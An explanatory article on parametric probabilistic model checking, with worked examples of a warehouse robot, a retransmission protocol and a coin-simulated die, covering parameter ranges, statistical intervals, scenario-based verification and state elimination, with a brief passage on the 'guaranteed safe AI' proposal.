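# Parametric probabilistic model checking: how far a model's probabilities can vary before a safety guarantee fails

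## What a probabilistic safety guarantee assumes

Probabilistic model checking is an automated way of proving statements about systems that behave partly at random. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model, with a probability for each possible next step, and states a requirement, such as that the probability of a collision is at most 1%. Software then checks the whole model to determine whether the requirement holds. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys about 25 years of applications, including airbags, pacemakers, satellites, wireless protocols and mobile robots. Parametric probabilistic model checking extends the method to cases where nobody knows the probabilities exactly. It replaces some of them with symbols and computes which values of those symbols satisfy the requirement.

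Such cases are common, and they matter because the proof is about the model. Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter synthesis for Markov models*, call the results of probabilistic model checking rigorous and add that their quality depends solely on the model. A guarantee of "at most 1%" therefore carries over to the actual robot or network only if the numbers in the model are right, or if the errors in them are too small to matter. One can calculate how small the errors must be.

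### Markov chains and reachability probabilities

The simplest model in use is the Markov chain. It has a set of states, one of which is the initial state, and, for every pair of states, a fixed probability of moving from the first to the second in one step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1 and depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there.

For example, a warehouse robot might carry a load along a corridor where people also walk. A model of this robot, with invented numbers, has three states: moving, arrived and collided. After each one-minute step, a moving robot is still moving with probability 0.9, has arrived with probability 0.0992, or has collided with probability 0.0008. A robot that has arrived or collided stays in that state with probability 1.

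The operator wants to know how likely the robot is to collide at any point in the trip. This is a reachability probability, meaning the probability that the chain, started in its initial state, ever enters a given set of target states. One way to find it is to add the probabilities of a collision in each minute. The robot may collide in the first minute (0.0008), or get through the first and collide in the second (0.9 × 0.0008), or get through two and collide in the third (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.0008), and so on without end. The sum is 0.0008 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.0008 × 10 = 0.008.

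An equation gives the same answer faster. Let x be the probability that a moving robot eventually collides. One minute later the robot is moving again, and its prospects are again x, or it has arrived, and the probability is 0, or it has collided, and the probability is 1. Hence

x = 0.9x + 0.0992 · 0 + 0.0008 · 1,

which gives 0.1x = 0.0008 and x = 0.008.

Larger chains need the equations, one for each state. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) gives their general form. The unknown for a state equals the sum, over all possible next states, of the probability of going there times the unknown for that next state. Target states get the value 1. States with no path to the target get the value 0, and finding them requires a separate inspection of the model's graph. Without that step, the equation for the arrived state would be p = p, which any number satisfies.

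A guarantee holds if the result meets a threshold, which is the largest failure probability (or smallest success probability) allowed. With a threshold of 1%, the robot passes because its failure probability is 0.8%. In safety-critical industries, the threshold often comes from outside the project. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to the "safety integrity levels" in technical standards, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure.

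### Models with choices

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Suppose the robot can also drive slowly, and that after a minute of doing so it is still moving with probability 0.95, has arrived with probability 0.0497 and has collided with probability 0.0003.

A policy (also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary) is a rule that chooses the action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines the next state, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The policy "always drive at normal speed" gives the chain above, with its 0.8%. The policy "always drive slowly" gives 0.0003 / 0.05 = 0.006, or 0.6%, but the robot then spends an average of twenty minutes in the corridor instead of ten. Any policy that mixes the two speeds gives a value between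 0.6% and 0.8%.

Policies that always take the same action in the same state are enough to find these two extremes, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker explain in an earlier chapter, also titled *Probabilistic Model Checking*. They are not always enough when there is a deadline. In the chapter's example, a robot has three steps to reach a goal on a small grid. In one square, its best choice is to go east if it gets there after one step and west if it gets there after two, so the policy must also depend on the number of steps taken.

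Whether the 0.6% or the 0.8% matters depends on who makes the choice. A designer who controls the speed needs only one good policy, which a model checker can find. Often, though, the choice represents something the designer can't control, such as an attacker's moves or the order in which parallel components run. The guarantee then has to hold for every policy, so the relevant figure is 0.8%.

### What a model checker takes in and returns

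A probabilistic model checker takes a model, which the user writes in the tool's modelling language, and a property written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system unfolds over time. In the notation of PRISM, one of the most widely used checkers, the robot's requirement is P≤0.01 [F collided], where F means "eventually". The checker answers yes or no. If the user writes P=? [F collided] instead, it returns the probability, here 0.008. For an MDP, the user asks for the smallest or largest value over all policies.

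As in the hand calculation, the checker first analyses the graph to find the states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1, then solves the equations for the rest. For large Markov chains it usually uses iterative methods, which approach the solution step by step, because exact elimination requires too much computation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol on chains with more than 10 billion states.

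Testing by simulation would give only an estimate. A simulation of a thousand trips would record eight collisions on average, but could easily record five or twelve. The model checker accounts for every possible run, including arbitrarily long ones, so its answer has no sampling error. This precision can mislead, because the model checker does not check whether the 0.0008 it was given is correct.

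### Where the probabilities come from

Small changes in the assumed probabilities can break the robot's guarantee. The table shows how the probability that the trip ends in a collision depends on the probabilities assumed for one minute of driving at normal speed.

| Still moving | Arrived | Collided | Collision at some point in the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0992 | 0.0008 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.0988 | 0.0012 | 1.2% |
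| 0.93 | 0.0692 | 0.0008 | 1.14% |

In the second row the risk per minute is higher by four in ten thousand, and the 1% bound fails. In the third row the risk per minute is back to its original value, but the robot takes longer to arrive, so it is exposed for longer and the bound fails again. A carefully checked collision rate therefore doesn't support the guarantee if the travel time is a guess.

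The Knuth-Yao algorithm, a textbook example, simulates a six-sided die by flipping coins. With fair coins, it produces a "two" with probability 1/6. Junges and colleagues require this probability to be above 3/20, which it is. They then replace the fair coin with two biased ones that come up heads with probabilities 2/5 and 7/10. The probability of a "two" drops to 1/10, so the requirement fails even though the algorithm is unchanged.

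In practice, few of these numbers are known well. Junges and colleagues list component failure rates, molecular reaction rates and packet loss in networks as often unknown or only partly known. A popular model of a wireless channel switches between two states, each with its own chance of losing a packet, and engineers can't look up those chances in a data sheet. Early in a design, a component's failure rate may still be undetermined because the engineers have not chosen a manufacturer.

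Probabilities for human behaviour are harder still to estimate. One study reviewed by Kwiatkowska and colleagues assesses a pharmacy's procedures, using a standard scheme to convert experts' estimates of working conditions and mental demands into probabilities of human error. Another takes the behaviour of diabetes patients with insulin pumps from a clinical dataset. The clinical data are surely the better source, but they describe particular patients in a particular period, and people adapt. For instance, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a failure rate from a million careful test miles would then no longer apply.

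A guarantee also depends on assumptions about the model's structure. If two redundant sensors each fail with probability at most one in a thousand, they fail together with probability at most one in a million, provided that the failures are independent. If a single power cut can disable both, the probability that they fail together may be as high as one in a thousand. The Markov property is another structural assumption. In the robot's model, it means that the brakes work as well in the fortieth minute as in the first. Replacing the model's probabilities with symbols can test the assumed values, but it does not by itself reveal a missing state or a hidden dependence.

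Kwiatkowska and colleagues, who developed the model checker PRISM, write in their chapter that verification results are only as reliable as the model, and that this matters especially where probabilities and times are difficult to measure. They also used PRISM to analyze a circuit design that gets reliable results from unreliable logic gates, and found an error in an earlier published calculation. The error had overstated the circuit's reliability in some settings and understated it in others.

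### Guaranteed-safe AI

A prominent proposal for the safety of AI systems depends on a model in the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its environment. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, such as a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation. Formally, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system observes. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that value,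 which must fall in a permissible range. An MDP is the special case in which the set contains a single distribution and the system sees the full state, and a probabilistic model checker can then serve as the verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that the guarantee is relative to the world model, but argues that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the hardest cases, and even a modest world model contains probabilities that someone had to supply.

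### From one set of numbers to a range

Suppose the robot's collision probability is estimated from one season of logs, and the operator considers any value between 0.0005 and 0.0015 per minute plausible. The 1% bound does not hold throughout that range, since the table shows that it fails at 0.0012. The operator will then want to know where in the range it begins to fail, and the margin of the guarantee, which is how far the assumed values can move, one at a time or all together, before it fails. If the operator can afford to measure only one of the assumed values properly, it should be the one that most influences the result.

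Rerunning an ordinary model checker with different probabilities helps only to a limited extent. Ten uncertain probabilities with ten trial values each give ten billion combinations, and a pass on all of them would still prove nothing about the values in between. Trying only the two ends of each range is not enough either. Jansen and colleagues point out that one uncertain quantity can occur on several transitions, so that a higher value helps in one state and does harm in another. The worst value may then lie between the two ends.

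Methods that treat the whole range at once came fairly late. The first algorithms for checking probabilistic programs date from the 1980s and were meant to show that randomised algorithms were correct. Those that computed a probability needed a concrete number for every transition. In 2004 C. Daws proposed a symbolic method for Markov chains. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe it, the method treats each transition probability as a letter of an alphabet and the chain as a machine that reads strings of these letters. It then removes states one by one until only a formula for the probability of reaching the target remains. Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang made the method more efficient, in part by merging states that behave alike. The tool PARAM implemented their version in 2010, and PRISM later incorporated it. In 2015 PROPhESY introduced faster ways of building the formula. Today PRISM and the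 newer Storm are the established general-purpose checkers.

Jansen and colleagues recall that reviewers of their first paper on parametric model checking called it "a fun problem that is unlikely to ever result in practical advancements". The early algorithms could handle only a handful of unknown quantities, but by 2022 the same group had reported fully automated analysis of models with millions of states and thousands of unknowns.

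## Choosing which probabilities to vary and over what range

In the robot's model, let c be the probability of a collision within the next minute and m the probability that the robot is still moving afterwards. The probability of arriving is then 1 − m − c. Replacing 0.0008, 0.9 and 0.0992 with c, m and 1 − m − c turns the model into a parametric Markov chain.

Jansen and colleagues define a parametric Markov chain as a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are polynomials in a finite set of parameters. An instantiation assigns a number to each parameter, which produces an ordinary Markov chain. Setting m = 0.9 and c = 0.0008, the nominal values assumed in the original guarantee, gives back the original robot model. A region is a set of instantiations, usually a box with one interval for each parameter, such as m between 0.88 and 0.92 and c between 0.0005 and 0.0015. For the die simulated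 with coins, Jansen and colleagues describe "almost fair" coins by a box in which each coin comes up heads with probability between 9/20 and 11/20.

Before running any software, the modeler has to decide which probabilities to treat as parameters, which transitions share a parameter, and what range each parameter can take. If these choices are poor, a proof can be correct but irrelevant to the real system.

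### A protocol with two unreliable channels

These decisions are easier to see in a network protocol than in the robot example. Storm's documentation uses a version of the bounded retransmission protocol, which sends a file, here split into two chunks, over channels that sometimes lose messages. The sender transmits each chunk in turn as a frame over channel K, where it arrives with probability pK. When the receiver gets a frame, it sends back an acknowledgement over channel L, where it arrives with probability pL. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender resends the frame, making at most five attempts per chunk. A bit attached to each frame lets the receiver recognise a repeat and acknowledge it without storing the chunk twice.

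If all five attempts at a chunk fail, the sender gives up and enters an error state. The probability of this must be at most 1%, written P≤0.01 [F s=5] in the model's notation. The sender can enter the error state even when the file is complete, because it can't detect that the last chunk arrived if all the acknowledgements for that chunk are lost.

Storm builds a chain of 135 states and 175 transitions from this description. With both reliabilities, pK and pL, at a nominal value of 0.85, it computes an error probability of about 0.0033, so the guarantee holds by a comfortable margin. The next section derives the formula in pK and pL that determines this margin.

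### One parameter or several

The sender may transmit up to ten frames, and the model uses the same pK for all of them. This treats channel K as equally reliable throughout the transfer, which is reasonable if the transfer lasts a few seconds. If it lasts all day, or the sender is a moving vehicle, the second chunk may need its own parameter.

Transitions should share a parameter if the same cause determines their probabilities, and otherwise have separate ones. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) models a vehicle crossing a grid with five types of terrain. The probability of slipping is the same in every square of a given type, so five parameters cover the whole grid. Transitions can also share a parameter when their probabilities are related but not equal. If frames and acknowledgements travel over the same radio link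 but a frame is ten times as long, one could write r for the probability that an acknowledgement survives and r¹⁰ for the probability that a frame does.

Whether probabilities vary together or independently can decide whether a guarantee holds. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a small chain whose only path to the target has probability p · (1 − p) · q, with p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The largest value is 17.5%, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7. If the two occurrences of p can differ, the first can be 0.6 while the second is 0.3, and the probability rises to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4%. A guarantee of "at most 20%" therefore holds if both occurrences have the same cause, and so must be equal, but fails if they can vary independently.

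An interval Markov chain always allows such differences. It gives each transition an interval of possible probabilities, and each state's probabilities can take any values in their intervals that add up to 1, regardless of the values chosen in other states. Interval chains are much easier to check than parametric ones, but they can't represent two states depending on the same unknown quantity. The chains with separate values include every chain with a shared value of p, so a proof for separate values also covers the shared case. However, checking separate values can give false alarms like the 29.4%, which no single value of p can produce.

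In the retransmission protocol, the worst case is the same whether or not the transmissions share a parameter. A more reliable transmission never makes an error more likely, so the worst case occurs when every transmission has the lowest reliability in its range. Sharing matters when a higher value helps in one place and does harm in another, as can happen when one transition has probability p and another has 1 − p.

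Frames in the protocol's model share a parameter, so all have the same probability of getting through, but each is lost independently of the others. Real interference often comes in bursts that can block all five attempts. Modelling bursts requires extra states, as in the two-state wireless channel mentioned earlier, and no value of pK can replace them.

### Regions that change the model

A region is well-defined if every instantiation in it gives an ordinary Markov chain, and some boxes fail this test. If the robot's m ranges up to 0.9995 and c up to 0.0015, the two add up to 1.001 at the upper corner, which leaves a negative probability of arriving. Heck and colleagues mention a state with five possible successors, each with its own parameter between 0.1 and 0.9, where the probabilities at one corner add up to 4.5. The problem doesn't arise in the retransmission protocol because its uncertain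 transitions come in pairs, p and 1 − p.

Most methods, including Storm's by default, require the region to be graph-preserving, meaning that each transition has either zero probability throughout the region or positive probability throughout it. For the protocol, the box from 0.1 to 0.9 for both reliabilities meets this condition, but the box from 0 to 1 does not, because channel K can no longer lose a frame when pK = 1.

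A reachability probability can jump when a transition's probability falls to zero. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the probability of reaching the target is p for every p below 1, and zero at p = 1. A simple chain behaves this way. From the first state, the system moves to the second with probability p and otherwise fails. From the second state, it reaches the target with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays where it is. If p is below 1, a system in the second state eventually reaches the target, so the overall probability of reaching it is p, or 99.9% at p = 0.999. If p is exactly 1, the system always moves to the second state and stays there forever, so the probability is zero.

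Assuming that an event never happens is therefore different in kind from assuming that it is very unlikely. In the robot's model, a robot that has arrived stays there with probability 1. Suppose instead that in each minute a faulty command has a one-in-a-billion chance of sending it back into the corridor. The robot then makes endless further trips, each with a 0.8% chance of a collision, so the probability that it ever collides is 1. A one-in-a-trillion chance gives the same result. This happens because the time horizon is unlimited. Over a single working day, the faulty command would barely change the probability of a collision. If a nominal probability is zero only because nobody has seen the event yet, and not because physics or the design rules it out, the modeller should add the transition with a small positive probability.

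### Ranges from experts

Early in a project, a range may be only an engineer's opinion that channel K delivers between 80% and 90% of frames. A proof over that range is still useful because it shows that if the channel delivers at least 80% of frames, the error probability is below the threshold. Anyone who doubts that the channel is this reliable can then check.

Experts often can't estimate a model's transition probabilities directly. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot. Few people can state the probability that one attempt at picking fails, since this requires knowing in detail how the Markov model divides up the task. But an operator who has watched 200 missions can say that about 80% succeeded and that they took 4.75 seconds on average. The paper's method, EPIK, searches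 for distributions of the transition probabilities that reproduce such observations, then uses them to predict unrecorded quantities, such as energy use. Some uncertainty about the parameters remains, because the fruit picker has three unknown probabilities, and in general quite different combinations of three numbers can produce the same success rate and average duration.

### Ranges from data

With test data, statistics gives a range and a confidence level. Suppose that in n independent trials an event occurs with frequency p̂, while its true probability is p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

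Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ w) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nw²).

To get an interval that misses the true value with probability at most δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for w, as *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) does for the transitions of an MDP:

w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The interval runs from p̂ − w to p̂ + w. If 8,500 of 10,000 test frames arrive and δ is 5%, w is 0.0136 and the range for pK is 0.836 to 0.864. Halving the width takes four times as many frames.

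The width w depends on n and δ but not on p̂, so it is the same for a rare event as for a common one. This makes Hoeffding's interval a bad choice for failure rates. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) compares Hoeffding's intervals with another kind and finds them poor when the true probability is close to zero or one. The Clopper-Pearson interval does better there because it uses the exact binomial distribution. Its upper end is the value of p at which the observed count or a lower one would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which the observed count or a higher one would have that probability. The table gives 95% intervals for three sets of data.

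| Data | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 8,500 of 10,000 frames arrive | 0.836 to 0.864 | 0.843 to 0.857 |
| 8 collisions in 10,000 minutes of driving | 0 to 0.0144 | 0.00035 to 0.0016 |
| No collisions in 10,000 minutes | 0 to 0.0136 | 0 to 0.00037 |

With m fixed at 0.9, the robot meets its 1% threshold as long as c is at most 0.001. Eight collisions in 10,000 minutes give a frequency of 0.0008, which is below that limit, but even the better interval extends well past it. The last row is relevant to probabilities of exactly zero, because 10,000 minutes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate above 0.0003.

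The region also isn't graph-preserving if an interval starts at zero. A common remedy is to replace the zero with a tiny positive number. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, assuming that the user already knows which transitions exist.

### Combining opinion and data

Bayesian methods start from a prior guess and correct it as data come in. Gerasimou and Zhao describe the usual form, in which the prior is a Beta distribution with a best guess p₀ and a strength n₀, the number of observations that the guess is worth. After n trials in which the event occurred k times, the new best guess is

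p₁ = (n₀ · p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n),

and its strength is n₀ + n. Suppose an engineer expects channel K to deliver 90% of frames and counts this opinion as 100 observations. If 336 of 400 test frames then arrive, the new estimate is (90 + 336) / 500 = 0.852. The interval that contains 95% of the updated distribution runs from about 0.82 to 0.88.

A confident but mistaken engineer can skew the estimate. If the opinion had counted as 10,000 observations, the same test would have moved the estimate only to 0.898. Suilen and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from an interval of guesses and an interval of strengths. The interval for the probability can widen again when new data contradict the prior, so their method can track a system whose probabilities change over time. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to such a system because it requires independent samples from one fixed distribution.

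### Several parameters at once

If pK and pL each have a 95% interval, the confidence that the resulting box contains both true values may be less than 95%, because either interval may be wrong. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, even if the errors are related. Allowing each of the two intervals an error probability of 2.5% is therefore enough for 95% confidence in the box.

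This widens the intervals only slightly. With 10,000 test messages on each channel, Hoeffding's w grows from 0.0136 to 0.0148. Even with a thousand parameters and 10,000 samples for each, it would be only 0.023. If a model checker then proves the guarantee for the whole box, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence, provided that the model's structure is right and the tests resemble actual use. One can also start from the margin and calculate how many samples are needed for the box to fit inside it.

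*What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the standard procedure for learning a model from samples, which divides the permitted error evenly over all transitions. Shared parameters allow a less wasteful division. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) pools the samples of all transitions that have the same expression and divides the error over distinct expressions only. Its largest model of a Mars rover has about 9.6 million transitions but only 1,543 distinct expressions, which depend on six parameters.

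They then go further and let different expressions inform each other. In a simple version of the rover model, the probability that a message gets through at a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of two satellite channels and v₁ and v₂ are known coefficients. An interval from l to u for this probability requires that

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.

Each position adds a constraint of this kind, and together the constraints define the region of possible values for θ₁ and θ₂. This region usually isn't a box, and it can be much smaller than the box formed by the separate intervals.

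Sometimes no parameter values satisfy all the constraints. If the model is right, this happens with probability at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty region as evidence against the model. This gives a rare opportunity to test the decision about which transitions share parameters against data. But because data from transitions with the same expression are pooled first, the test can't reveal that two of those transitions behave differently. Their intervals have to be compared before pooling. If 85% of frames get through in the morning and 70% in the evening, on thousands of frames each, then a single pK for the whole day is wrong.

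### A distribution instead of a worst case

A worst-case range treats every value in it the same. This is appropriate for a quantity that is fixed but unknown, such as the failure rate of a component already installed. Other quantities, such as the wind, change from day to day. A delivery drone that copes with nearly all weather may have no safe route in a rare storm. If the range includes the storm, the guarantee fails, and the result doesn't show how well the drone does on other days.

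Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, therefore ask how likely randomly drawn parameter values are to satisfy the guarantee, which they call the satisfaction probability. Each day's weather fixes the parameters, and the flight then succeeds with a probability that depends on them. A typical result has the form "on at least 90% of days, the drone can reach its goal with probability at least 90%".

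The scenario approach estimates the outer layer by sampling. It draws N sets of parameter values, runs an ordinary model checker on each resulting model, and counts the number k that violate the guarantee. For a threshold fixed in advance, as in a safety guarantee, and a chosen confidence β, the satisfaction probability is at least t, where t solves

(1 − β) / N = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) · (1 − t)ⁱ · tᴺ⁻ⁱ.

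Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The right-hand side is the probability of at most k violations if the satisfaction probability were t. If all N samples violate the guarantee, the bound is zero. At 90% confidence, the bound is 0.388 with 2 violations in 10 samples and 0.654 with 20 in 100.

If no sample violates the guarantee, the equation reduces to t = ((1 − β)/N)^(1/N). For a thousand samples and 99.9% confidence, t is 0.986, so a new draw violates the guarantee with probability at most 1.4%. Badings and colleagues give a simpler formula, t = (1 − β)^(1/N), for when one sets the threshold at the worst result after seeing them all. At 90% confidence, this gives 0.794 for ten samples and 0.977 for a hundred.

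The bound for a fixed threshold is more cautious than it needs to be. Once the threshold is fixed, each sample is a trial that either passes or fails, so the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound also applies. It has the same equation without the division by N, and for 2 violations in 10 samples it gives 0.55 instead of 0.388. Similarly, *What Are the Odds?* proves that one scenario-based method for computing the intervals of single transitions is a weaker version of Clopper-Pearson.

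The method's great advantage is that the number of samples does not depend on how many states or parameters the model has. Badings and colleagues apply it to a drone model with 900 parameters and about 10,000 states, where a flight plan must reach the target with probability at least 0.9. With 5,000 samples and all weather conditions equally likely, the satisfaction probability is at least 0.906 at 99.99% confidence. When northbound wind is twice as likely as wind in other directions, the bound drops to 0.770. Sampling and checking took 9.5 minutes.

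On up to 9.4% of days, a flight's success probability may be anything below 0.9, so the guaranteed average over all days is only 0.906 × 0.9, or about 82%. The figures assume that the operator knows the day's weather before choosing a policy and can choose a new one every day. Using a single policy in all conditions requires a different analysis, which *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) provides.

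The samples must also be independent draws from the distribution that the system will meet, and each must be graph-preserving. The analyst must be able to sample from this distribution but doesn't need to write it down. Weather samples from consecutive days in June are not independent, because one day's weather resembles the next, and they don't represent the conditions that the system will meet in January.

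Published examples often use a uniform distribution for lack of anything better. For a retransmission protocol with 256 chunks, a threshold of 0.5 and 25,000 samples, Badings and colleagues find that between 7% and 9% of parameter values satisfy the requirement. Under a uniform distribution, a channel that loses nearly everything is as likely as a good one, so that percentage describes the chosen box of parameter values rather than any actual network. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) state in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* that the uniform distribution in their experiments is a testing assumption, not a measurement.

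A satisfaction probability does not show *where* in the region the guarantee fails. Chi and colleagues address this by fitting a polynomial to the results at the sampled points, as a cheap substitute for the model checker. To ensure with confidence 1 − η that the polynomial's error exceeds a computed margin on at most a fraction ε of the parameter values, weighted by their distribution, it is enough to take

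(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + M + 1)

samples, where M is the number of terms in the polynomial. Here the number of parameters does matter. With ε = 1%, η = 0.1% and a polynomial of degree four, two parameters require 4,582 samples and six require 43,582. In practice, Chi and colleagues found that polynomials fitted in this way could follow the samples too closely and do badly elsewhere. Their experiments use a modified fit without the formal guarantee, which they check against fresh samples. They also acknowledge that exact methods, when they finish, give stronger information about the region and need no random testing to establish it.

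## Computing the failure probability as a formula in the parameters

The equation for the robot's collision probability x can be solved with symbols as well as with numbers. With c and m in place of 0.0008 and 0.9, it reads x = m·x + c, and its solution is

x = c / (1 − m).

This formula gives all three collision probabilities in the first section's table. It also shows that the robot meets its 1% threshold exactly when c ≤ 0.01(1 − m). The expected length of the trip is 1 / (1 − m) minutes.

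A formula that gives the probability of interest for every choice of parameter values is a solution function. For a parametric Markov chain it is a fraction with a polynomial above the line and another below. Jansen and colleagues give the one for the die simulated with two coins. If the coins come up heads with probabilities x and y, the chance of a "two" is

x · (1 − y) · (1 − x) / (1 − x·y).

The formula gives the same results as before for the fair and the biased coins. Once we have it, we can try another pair of coins without analysing the 13-state chain again. A running system can also re-evaluate its formula whenever monitoring produces new estimates of the parameters.

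### Removing states one at a time

The usual way to find a solution function is state elimination, which Daws proposed in 2004. Jansen and colleagues use a four-state chain that can be solved by hand. From the initial state s₁, the system moves to s₂ with probability x and otherwise fails, ending in s₀. From s₂, it returns to s₁ with probability y and otherwise reaches the target, s₃.

The first step removes s₂ by replacing the paths through it with direct transitions. The path from s₁ through s₂ to the target becomes a transition with probability x(1 − y), and the path from s₁ through s₂ back to s₁ becomes a self-loop with probability xy.

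State s₁ now has a self-loop, a transition to itself, with probability xy. The system can take this loop any number of times before leaving, which multiplies the probability of each exit by 1 + xy + (xy)² + … = 1 / (1 − xy). The second step therefore deletes the loop and divides the probabilities of the other two transitions by 1 − xy.

| Transition from s₁ | At the start | After removing s₂ | After removing the self-loop |
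|---|---|---|---|
| to s₂ | x | – | – |
| to s₁ | – | xy | – |
| to the target s₃ | – | x(1 − y) | x(1 − y) / (1 − xy) |
| to failure s₀ | 1 − x | 1 − x | (1 − x) / (1 − xy) |

Only one transition to the target remains, and its label is the solution function, x(1 − y) / (1 − xy). When x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, the function equals about 0.82. Solving larger chains means repeating the same two operations many times.

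Removing a self-loop assumes that the system eventually leaves the state, which is one reason regions have to be graph-preserving. In the previous section's chain, removing the loop gives (1 − p) / (1 − p), which the software simplifies to 1. The resulting solution function, p, gives 1 at p = 1, where the true probability of reaching the target drops to 0.

The order of elimination matters because removing a state with 20 predecessors and 20 successors can create 400 short-cuts, while removing one with a single predecessor and successor creates only one. Finding the best order is NP-hard even in a simpler, related problem about automata, so tools rely on rules of thumb. Some fix the order in advance, and others revise it as the expressions grow.

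### Gaussian elimination without fractions

State elimination solves a system of linear equations. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of reaching the target from s₁ and s₂. Removing s₂ amounts to substituting p₂ = y·p₁ + (1 − y) into p₁ = x·p₂, and removing the self-loop amounts to solving the result for p₁. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, performs the same steps on a matrix of coefficients.

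When the coefficients are polynomials, each division in Gaussian elimination produces fractions of polynomials. These fractions grow quickly unless the software cancels common factors, and finding those factors takes a lot of computation. Cross-multiplying the equations instead of dividing avoids fractions, but the degree of the polynomials can then double at every step.

Fraction-free elimination multiplies crosswise and then divides by a polynomial known to be a factor of the result. If aᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j, step k replaces it with

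(aₖₖ · aᵢⱼ − aᵢₖ · aₖⱼ) / (the pivot of the previous step),

where the pivot is the diagonal entry used to remove an unknown. The division always comes out exactly, so every entry remains a polynomial and the software never has to search for common factors. If the original entries have degree 1, the entries after ten steps have degree at most 11, compared with up to 1,024 for crosswise multiplication alone.

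In the experiments that Jansen and colleagues summarise, state elimination is still much faster than fraction-free elimination on most models. Fraction-free elimination seems to help when the chain is dense, with transitions between a large share of its states.

### The formula for the retransmission protocol

The retransmission protocol is regular enough to solve by hand. An attempt succeeds if both the frame and its acknowledgement arrive, so it fails with probability 1 − pK·pL. All five attempts at a chunk fail with probability (1 − pK·pL)⁵. The sender avoids the error state only if this happens to neither chunk, which gives

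failure = 1 − (1 − (1 − pK·pL)⁵)².

With both reliabilities at 0.85, an attempt fails with probability 0.2775, a chunk with probability 0.001646 and the transfer with probability 0.00329. This agrees with Storm's result.

The formula contains no fraction because the model counts the attempts and so never returns to an earlier state. Unlike a single run of the model checker, the formula also shows that the two reliabilities matter only through their product, so a frame channel at 95% and an acknowledgement channel at 76% are as good as two channels at 85%. Replacing the exponent 2 with 256 gives the failure probability for a file of 256 chunks, which is about 34%.

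### Why formulas explode

Tools often store a polynomial as a sum of monomials, which are products of parameters with a coefficient. Writing z for pK·pL and multiplying out the protocol's formula gives ten of them:

1 − 25z² + 100z³ − 200z⁴ + 250z⁵ − 210z⁶ + 120z⁷ − 45z⁸ + 10z⁹ − z¹⁰.

This is harder to read and harder to evaluate accurately. At the nominal values, terms as large as 54 cancel to leave 0.0033, so small rounding errors in the terms can be large relative to the result.

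If each of the ten possible attempts had its own two reliabilities, the same formula would have 962 monomials. Jansen and colleagues give an even simpler case of such growth, a chain with n parameters and n + 2 states. The system has to get through n steps and survives step i with probability 1 − xᵢ, so it reaches the target with probability

(1 − x₁) · (1 − x₂) · … · (1 − xₙ).

This formula has 2ⁿ monomials when multiplied out, about a million for 20 parameters and a billion for 30. The factored version is short, but not every solution function factors this compactly. In general, the time needed to compute a solution function grows polynomially with the number of states and the degree of the transition probabilities, but exponentially with the number of parameters.

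Large models with few parameters can therefore be manageable. Jansen and colleagues report a chain with about 300,000 states and 400,000 transitions for a version of the NAND circuit, which gets reliable results from unreliable logic gates. The chain's solution function has 4,640 monomials of degree up to 200 and took about 90 seconds to compute.

Bayesian networks show how far the number of parameters can go in favourable cases. A Bayesian network describes random variables and how the probabilities of each depend on certain others. Salmani and Katoen (2021), in *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, turn such a network into a Markov chain that determines one variable at a time and forgets a value once no later variable depends on it. In their small example, a farmer tests a cow for pregnancy with a urine test and a blood test, which miss a pregnancy with probabilities p and q. If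 both tests are negative, their figures imply that the cow is pregnant after all with probability

p·q / (p·q + 0.119).

With p = 0.36 and q = 0.27, the failure probability is about 45%. The farmer wants at most 20%, which would require cutting p to 0.11 or q to 0.083.
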